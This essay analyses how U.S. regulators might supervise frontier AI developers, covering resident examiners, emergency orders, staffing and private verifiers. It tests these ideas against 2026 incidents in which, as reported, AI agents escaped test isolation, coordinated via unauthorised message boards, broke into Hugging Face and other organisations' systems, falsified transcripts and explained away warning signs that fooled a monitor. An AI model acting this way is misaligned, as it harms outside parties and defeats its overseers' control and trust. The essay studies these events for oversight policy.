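A duty that covers a whole company does little good unless someone outside the company can check whether its staff carry it out. Supervising an AI developer would mean giving officials a permanent right to read internal test results, question engineers and follow each model from training into use, much as bank examiners read a large bank's risk reports all year. Officials would also need a standard to judge the company against and the power to act on what they found. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published one of the most detailed American plans for this kind of supervision, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026.

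### Which companies the blueprint would cover

A developer would qualify only if it had trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. A company can calculate both figures itself.

The spending floor is a tenth of the $1 billion that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, so Birch, the invented start-up with one very large model, would come under the regime. Cedar, the retailer with 20 modest models, would not, because none of them reaches 10^26. A company's duties would begin when it started a large training run, before a dangerous model existed. Because the test counts only the past year's spending, a developer that trained a powerful model and then ran short of money could drop out of the regime while still holding the weights. It would be safer to keep a company covered for as long as it held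 such a model.

The regulator would review the compute figure on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. The regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Following a framework, and having an adequate one

Each covered developer would publish a safety framework dealing with five risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
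- hacking;
- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns;
- autonomy, which includes loss of human control.

For each risk, the company would explain how it tests its models, why those tests are good enough, which results would require it to respond, and when it would notify the government. It would also name an officer responsible for the framework.

Officials would then make two checks. *Compliance assurance* establishes whether the developer does what its framework promises, and *adequacy assurance* establishes whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that completes 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 45 per cent. The developer complies without adding any safeguards. But if its testers always use a poor scaffold, a skilled attacker might get the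 model to complete 70 per cent, and only the adequacy check would expose the problem. Silicon Valley Bank's managers exploited a similar gap in their own interest-rate limit.

The regulator would write the minimum standards and revise them regularly, using companies' published practices, independent research and its own findings. It could never accept a lower margin of safety than before. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* justifies this by claiming that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. California may move the same way. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

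Under the blueprint, private bodies might one day check compliance, but the government itself would always judge adequacy, because deciding what is safe enough is a matter of public policy. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival proposal before Congress, licensed private verifiers would assess whether a developer's framework and risk controls achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". That would spare the government much work but give private bodies much of the decision about how much risk the public should bear.

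### Inspecting the firm and testing its models

The blueprint calls for a resident federal team to examine the company's practices and separate federal evaluators to test its models. The group based the resident team on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Each kind of staff can catch problems the other misses. The evaluators may find that a model has crossed a danger threshold without any response from the developer, while the resident team may find that the developer never ran its tests.

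Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* illustrates how resident examiners could work with a fictional company, Unicorn AI, the 12th developer to come under the law. A team of 10 to 12 examiners reads the company's test results and the records of who raised which problem with whom. They do not approve its research or sit in on product decisions. After two years they know which of its tests are rigorous, and they notice when an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two.

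Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before using a new model internally. Specialists from a national laboratory then have 30 days to test the model without its safeguards, in an environment the government controls. If they find no problems, Unicorn may go ahead, though it faces another evaluation before external release. In the story, the specialists get much further on hacking tasks than Unicorn's own testers had, far enough that the model crosses a threshold in Unicorn's framework. Unicorn has seven days to propose a remedy, and it keeps the model out of use for a few weeks while it repeats its tests and adds safeguards.

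This requires approval for individual models within a scheme built around the firm. Approval is automatic once the time limit expires, which protects companies from indefinite delay but would also let an understaffed agency clear models without examining them properly. The story is also a favorable illustration of the scheme, since nobody at Unicorn refuses to cooperate and nobody sues.

A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would require a similar review without resident examiners. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency 30 days with a covered model, or 60 with an extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill would also require a review after "substantial modifications". Resident examiners could have spotted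 such changes while engineers were making them.

### Quarterly reports on automated research

Developers increasingly use their own models to do AI research. The blueprint treats this as a special danger because it could speed up every other risk while leaving humans less able to check the work. Its proposed remedy is modeled on Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, which require public companies to report every quarter and disclose major events in between.

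Each developer would report how far it had automated four kinds of work: preparing data and training inputs, designing algorithms, running experiments, and testing for safety. The main measure would be the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each category. The developer would also report how many of the AI systems' outputs a person had reviewed, and whether reviewers had enough time and information to judge them. It would have to report any material change within four business days. The filings would stay confidential, except for summaries of the safety category and an annual report combining all the developers' figures.

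Computing records are harder to exaggerate than estimates of saved labour, but the share of computing used by autonomous systems can mislead. If those systems use 30 of a company's 100 units and the company adds 50 units of human-directed experiments, their share falls from 30 to 20 per cent although they use as much computing as before. Developers should therefore report absolute amounts as well. In the Unicorn story, the resident examiners file their own estimates each quarter, which officials can compare with the company's numbers.

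This idea has begun to reach Congress. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. California's advisers went further and recommended a power to cap this use of AI.

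### Private verifiers in three phases

Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the government to run short of examiners as the number of developers and models grows. Private verifiers could take on some compliance checks, one risk area at a time, once an official had certified that enough of them were qualified.

| Phase | Who examines each developer in each risk area |
|---|---|
| One | The government |
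| Two | The government, and a private verifier that the developer chooses |
| Three | A private verifier that the developer chooses, and another that the government assigns |

In the second phase, private verifiers would repeat the government's examinations so that officials could compare the verifiers' findings with their own before relying on them. This would not save the government any work. With ten developers and five risk areas, officials would carry out 50 examinations per round in each of the first two phases. In the third phase, the government would still do some of the examinations so that its staff kept their skills.

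Boeing picked the employees who made findings on the FAA's behalf, and the agency's experience with that arrangement shows why the choice of examiner matters. Under the blueprint, developers would pay their verifiers through a fund that the regulator controls. Verifiers and government teams would rotate, and rules would limit staff moves between examiners and the companies they examine. A large difference between two examinations would prompt a review. A verifier might receive some protection from lawsuits while officials were doing the same work, but would lose it once the public depended on its findings.

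One of these safeguards, the blueprint's cap on the share of a verifier's income that could come from any one developer, would be awkward in such a small market. If there were only five developers, even a verifier that worked equally for all of them would get 20 per cent of its fees from each, so a lower cap would be impossible to meet without other customers. The group would adjust the cap to the size of the market, so the cap would probably have to start high.

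California is already preparing for private verifiers. Governor Newsom has signed one law that creates a framework for independent verification bodies and another that sets up a state register of AI auditors.

### 72-hour emergency orders

As a last resort, the blueprint would let the government order a developer to halt a model's development, internal use or release, add particular safeguards, or recall a model already in service. Only senior officials named in the statute could issue such an order. It would take effect at once and expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court quickly reviewed the case, up to a fixed limit. To keep the order in place, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

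Under these limits, officials in the Claude Fable 5 dispute would have had to go to court within three days of restricting the model and defend their evidence there. The process still favours the government in one respect, because a company would lose at least three days of business before any judge reviewed the case. Most disputes should never reach court, since a developer's framework would have to state when it will stop developing or deploying a model.

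The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill might therefore not cover a newly released system for its first year, and it would not cover a model that a developer used only internally.

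### A hazard scale for resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned document, proposes embedding independent federal examiners in the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to buildings and models, and would check safeguards during each model's development. They would look only at national security and stay out of business decisions and content moderation. The document cites several precedents, including the Pentagon's practice of stationing inspectors in weapons factories.

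Its more distinctive proposal is a common hazard scale. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, and health officials assign laboratories to biosafety levels, each with its own precautions. Within six months, several agencies would publish a comparable scale for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A higher rating would require stronger safeguards. Examiners would be attached to the company, while the safeguards they enforced would depend on the model.

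The scale would give examiners a way to say how much protection is enough, which the Americans for Responsible Innovation plan also needs. But a model's rating could become outdated as soon as somebody built a better scaffold for it. Biosafety offers a partial answer, because laboratories consider the work they are doing as well as the microbe. A hazard rating could likewise cover a model together with its tools and access, and examiners could ask for a new rating when those changed.

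The document omits much that the August blueprint specifies, including which companies count as the most advanced and whether examiners could stop a model from being used. It adds duties for military AI. Defence contractors would have to disclose known risks and incidents, and could face penalties for knowingly concealing serious ones.

### Evaluators and auditors by invitation

None of these proposals is law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 but will face a Republican president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. For now, outsiders can examine a developer from inside only as far as it allows.

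Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could start work years before Congress created a corps of federal examiners, and could learn what access examiners need. But the companies can also narrow the evaluators' access or send them away. In a letter to Senate leaders four days after Amodei's essay, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called the leading developers' transparency pledges a step forward but "ultimately only voluntary".

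The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is broader. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
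- an internal team that checks these controls and repairs them;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board, which oversees the internal team and receives the auditor's reports.

The layers resemble the American rules for public companies' accounts, under which managers maintain financial controls, an outside auditor checks them and an independent committee of directors oversees the auditor. But financial auditors work from detailed accounting standards, while the Accord's signatories are to meet regularly and set their own. The Accord's auditors will therefore mostly check compliance with the signatories' standards, and nobody outside the industry will be responsible for judging whether those standards are adequate. There is also no formal enforcement, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, though Trump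 called the agreement "morally binding".

Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It first met in late October, and one of its jobs is to consider how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. By December, officials had met again with the Accord's signatories.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* identifies the task force's chair as Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Clayton has referred to both Federal Reserve and SEC methods, which would lead to quite different regimes. The Federal Reserve relies on resident teams, while the SEC relies more on disclosure, private auditors and penalties for violations. The Accord is closer to the SEC's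 approach, but has no penalties.

### How many examiners the government would need

The figure of 10 to 12 examiners at Unicorn AI is a guess from a work of fiction, so comparing it with existing teams is useful. The NRC has usually kept at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, while about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, roughly 70 from the OCC and 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

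| Size of each resident team | Five developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2, as at a nuclear plant | 10 | 20 |
| 12, as at Unicorn AI | 60 | 120 |
| 110, as at JPMorgan Chase | 550 | 1,100 |

Two people would be too few, because AI examiners would have to follow models that change every few weeks, while reactor inspectors work from a detailed licence at a plant that changes slowly. The bank figure is probably too high, because JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in many different businesses. Two examiners for each of the blueprint's five risks and two for computer security would come to 12, so the fictional team is a reasonable starting point.

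The regulator would also need testers. At the UK AI Security Institute's early rate of about two researcher-years per model, the 18 leading models that four companies released in a year would require 36 testers, and twice as many models from ten developers would require 72. With the resident teams, the regulator would need about 100 people for five developers and 190 for ten. Lawyers, standards writers and managers might add half as many again, for a total of roughly 150 to 300. At an assumed $400,000 per person for pay, security and overheads, the regulator would cost $60 million to $120 million a year, or about $12 million per developer.

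Recruitment would therefore be a bigger obstacle than money. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. The blueprint suggests using a national laboratory's special hiring and pay powers.

Large teams can also miss important risks. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades by its Chief Investment Office, even though many examiners worked inside the bank. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that New York Fed staff had planned to examine that office but never did. A resident team at an AI developer would need a list of subjects it must examine every year, even when other issues arise. The list should include internal use of unreleased models.

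### Dependence, comparison and entrenchment

Because there are so few frontier developers, a regulator could afford resident teams, but it would also depend more on each developer. Examiners would learn most of what they know about frontier AI from the engineers they are supposed to check. Khan (2026) warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on an OpenAI proposal, that agreed evaluation methods and certified assessors do not yet exist, and that the firms would help develop the methods used to evaluate them. Examiners might also hope for a job with one of the few companies that value their skills. *Regulatory capture* often begins this way, without bribery, as officials come to see problems as the industry does.

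Rotating examiners reduces this danger, but new examiners know less about the company. Unicorn's examiners were valuable because they had watched the company for two years, and a new team would not have known that a six-week test had shrunk to two weeks. Replacing a third of each team every year would preserve more of that knowledge than replacing everyone at once.

The small number of AI developers would make comparing them less of a problem than it seems, since the Federal Reserve's programme for the most important banks covers only eight. But bank regulators have learned which warning signs matter from the records of hundreds of failures, and AI examiners would have few such records. If all the developers used the same weak test for sabotage, comparing them would make the test look like good practice. Government evaluators with their own tests could correct some of these misjudgements.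 Having so few developers also makes it harder to report findings confidentially, because readers of a combined report on five companies might guess which one was far ahead.

Supervision could also protect established companies. The blueprint's safety floor can only rise, and officials would base it partly on what leading developers have shown is feasible, so each expensive precaution those developers adopt could become a requirement for new entrants. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice chair of the task force, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that rules should not lock "today's industry structure into law", although OpenAI would be among those to benefit if they did. The Accord raises a more direct concern because competitors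 are meeting to set standards together. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

The blueprint's threshold keeps ordinary start-ups out, which answers part of the objection, but the burden would still fall unevenly on the companies above it. If the regulator charged every developer the same $12 million, the fee would equal 12 per cent of training costs for a company spending $100 million and 0.12 per cent for one spending $10 billion. Congress could avoid that by setting the fee in proportion to spending. The time senior engineers spend answering examiners' questions would be harder to even out, since a small company has fewer engineers to spare.

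## Both approaches tested on four events of 2026

The United States has neither a compulsory approval gate for AI models nor resident examiners inside the companies that build them, so nobody can compare their records. The next best test is to ask what each would probably have done in real events. For each event, the questions are whether an approval gate would have applied to the model, whether an examiner inside the firm would have seen the problem, and what power officials would have needed to act on it. The events are on record, mostly in the companies' own accounts, but any answer about what a regulator would have done is a judgement made with hindsight.

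### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computers. It gave the tasks to *agents*, copies of a model that work with little supervision. OpenAI intended to keep the agents offline and isolated from one another, but many found ways to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for ways to cheat on the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran commands on 41 of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

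In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a requirement that applied only at public release would not have covered it. Even SB 1047's risk assessment would have come too late, because developers could test a model before completing the assessment. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without the safeguards in the version that customers use. OpenAI started those runs in the same week that the government reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for broad launch,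 but that clearance did not control how OpenAI used the model internally.

An earlier gate might have helped if officials had made a secure test environment a condition of a training permit, though they would then have been judging the company's computer security more than its model. Approval gates also create some risk of this kind, because a regulator that wants to know how well a model can hack must have somebody test it with its safeguards off. Government testers can have accidents too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. In that case the model had internet access by design.

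An examiner inside OpenAI would have had several chances to notice trouble. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents crashed an internal service, staff found that agents had also taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, although the response leaders had not realized that agents were working together. Agents set up a new message board the next day.

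An examiner who read the incident log would probably have seen the July crash, and perhaps the June alert. Whether the examiner would have objected is much less certain. OpenAI's own staff had the June facts, and Silicon Valley Bank's examiners were slow to act on problems they had identified.

The gap in monitoring would have been easier to spot. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehaviour, and it covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. An examiner could have found the gap just by asking which uses of the strongest models nobody was watching. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

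Besides finding the problem, an overseer would have needed the power to stop the tests, or to refuse the restart on 7 July until OpenAI could explain what the agents had been doing. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for itself. After one of its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

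On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that among 141,006 test runs the company found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside partner that built the exercises, had left the connection open.

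The models did different things once they were online:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

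Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

A release gate would have applied to Opus 4.7, and to Mythos 5 if the law counted access for selected partners as a release. It would not have covered the research model. Anthropic regularly runs these exercises before releasing a model, so the records a regulator would ask for might well have contained the evidence, but it would have been hard to find by hand. An official who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of opening any of the six.

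Officials could also have tested for the behaviour directly, though someone would have had to think of the test first. When Anthropic later built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, against roughly 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe, because it had never tried an exercise that had no solution within its limits and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

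An examiner would have done better by ordering a search. Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting to look, so an earlier search would probably have found them too. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and after the fact. OpenAI had also left its hacking tests outside its strongest monitoring, so an examiner who only compared the two companies might have mistaken the gap in monitoring for normal practice.

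The examiner would also have needed authority over Irregular, much as the FDA needs to inspect a drug maker's suppliers. By the end of August, Anthropic was asking its outside testers to follow rules a regulator could have written. Testers were to verify before each test that the environment was sealed, confirm that the task was solvable, tell the model what was off limits, and monitor the run as it happened.

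Anthropic's explanation has changed since July. It first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, which seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of a simulation. After a fuller investigation, which also found a fourth incident from January, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and had been reckless. This affects the choice of target because a wrongly connected network is a fault in the firm's operations that it can fix without changing the model, while a tendency to explain away warning signs goes wherever the model goes. Anthropic thinks this tendency is unlikely to appear in ordinary use, and that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it first disclosed.

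### Anthropic's rewritten safety policy

In February Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, without changing any model. It had previously called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February, dropped that commitment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company now promises to delay development in only two situations:

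- it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one;
- it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

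Anthropic (2026) explained that it could not meet the strictest requirements alone, that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, and that governments had moved slowly. The policy adds that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the company did not lower any existing protection and that an escape clause in the old policy already let it relax its standards if competitors did not match them. They also point out that the old pledge unintentionally gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

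An approval gate would not have applied, because there was no new model. An examiner would have added little, because Anthropic published the change. Officials would have needed the power to reject it, which the state laws do not give them. Even the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation might not have been enough. Its federal minimum could never be lowered, but companies could still drop promises that went beyond it, and officials would have had little evidence that one company could feasibly pause alone.

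A model gate would address this event indirectly, because the developer's promise to pause would matter less if officials could keep a dangerous model off the market. If the gate applied to every developer, it would also answer Anthropic's complaint about acting alone. But it would take effect only when a dangerous model came up for approval, and a weaker company policy can affect security and research long before then.

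The rewrite complicates Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that firms are a steadier target than models. The list of leading companies may be steady, but their rules are less so. Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy by 26 May, though some of the revisions may have been minor. Counting the rewrite, the company issued four versions of its policy and two new leading models from late February to the end of May.

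The new policy did give outsiders some information by requiring a risk report every three to six months, which covers unreleased models if they pose significantly more risk than public ones. In August one of these reports disclosed that Anthropic had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A release gate would not have revealed this unreleased model.

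### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The evidence for the last event is a press account of a company's private tests, which is much weaker than the technical reports on Hugging Face. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, wrote that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

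An approval gate would have applied here, since OpenAI was planning a public release, but OpenAI stopped the release without one. If it had gone ahead, official testers would have had to find the fault themselves or see OpenAI's results. An examiner would probably have seen both the results and the company's internal argument about what to do with them. Since the reported decision concerned public release, an examiner could also have asked whether OpenAI's staff could still use the model.

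OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the report. A regulator that had to approve models before release would have had to decide whether Astra was a new model or a repaired version of the one OpenAI had held back, and whether to repeat the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed. Repeating the tests would have been safer in either case.

### The answers side by side

Whether each model was heading for release is mostly a matter of fact. The last two columns are judgements.

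| Event | Would an approval gate have applied? | Would an examiner have seen the problem? | What power would officials have needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Not a release gate, for the main model; a training permit might have covered the test environment | Probably the July crash; possibly the gap in monitoring | To stop a test and refuse its restart |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Yes for Opus 4.7; perhaps for Mythos 5; no for the research model | Probably, by ordering a search of the test records | To order that search and set rules for outside testers |
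| Anthropic's policy rewrite | No | Yes, because it was public | To reject a weaker policy, or set the same minimum for every developer |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, for the planned release | Probably, in the test results | None in the event; otherwise, to withhold the model |

### Remedies against firms and against models

After the break-ins, Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble and restarted them once it had new controls in place. OpenAI stopped the test involved and later paused some of its training. A regulator could order similar pauses. A pause is narrower than a penalty on the whole company, and it lets customers keep the products they already use. Officials might therefore be willing to order one on incomplete evidence, which they would need to do if agents can go from setting up a message board to breaking into another company in three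 days.

Withholding a model is least disruptive before release, when no customer depends on it. Limiting a model can also work well. OpenAI found that its customer software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during the same hacking test. That suggests a regulator could sometimes allow a model with its safeguards on and forbid its use without them. Withdrawing a released model is much more disruptive, as when the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut customers off in June.

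All these remedies depend on the developer knowing which models it has. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every version of the research model and locked away the weights, but on 29 July it found another version still running. On 19 July, before that shutdown, agents using a different internal model had regained access to one of OpenAI's systems through material the earlier agents left behind. An order naming one model would not have ended the incident, and an order covering related models would have relied on OpenAI's records to identify them.

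Once a developer publishes a model's weights, officials can no longer withhold or withdraw the model. None of the four events involved published weights. If the Hugging Face agents had been running an open-weight model, OpenAI could have stopped its own tests but not anyone else's. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. Officials could still fine the developer of an open-weight model or restrict the developer's next release.

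Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. Heavy fines for admitted accidents could make the next company less likely to search its records. Wijk and colleagues write that they were conscious, while drafting and editing, that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. Fines for hiding an incident or ignoring an order would do less harm to disclosure. They would have to be large enough for a developer to notice, which is true of the EU's revenue-based fines but not the states' fines.

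Replacing managers makes sense when a firm's leaders know about a problem and will not fix it. At OpenAI, the May and June warnings did not reach the people leading the July response, so an order specifying who must be told about an alert and who may stop a test would have addressed the cause more directly. Anthropic's policy rewrite is also a poor case for personal penalties. The policy lets the board approve changes, the company announced this one openly, and no law required the old pledge.

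### Limits of the comparison

These cases came to light partly by luck and partly by choice. The public might never have heard about Anthropic's tests if the company had not searched its records and published the results. Other companies may have had similar accidents that nobody has looked for. All four events come from two American companies that keep their best models' weights private, so they reveal little about Meta, a Chinese developer or a start-up like Birch.

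The choice of events probably favours examiners. Three of the four took place inside a company or concerned its internal rules, where a release gate has little effect. Gates would look much better if the list included a customer using a newly released model to build a weapon. The list also leaves out both approaches' successes, because a dangerous model that officials rejected, or a weakness that an examiner persuaded a firm to fix, would leave no incident to study.

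The claims about what would have happened rest on evidence that the companies produced afterwards. OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the break-in, so its estimate of a day's warning may not hold for a different kind of incident. Records can also mislead. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team checked, although OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors use. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

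The outside inquiry at OpenAI was also narrow. OpenAI set its dates as 26 June to 13 July, gave the three investigators six days on its premises and could remove non-public information from their report. The inquiry did not cover the warnings in May or OpenAI's own handling of the incident. It therefore could not explain why staff let the tests continue, which is the main thing we would need to know to judge whether an examiner would have done better. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The table's "probably" assumes an examiner with at least that much access.
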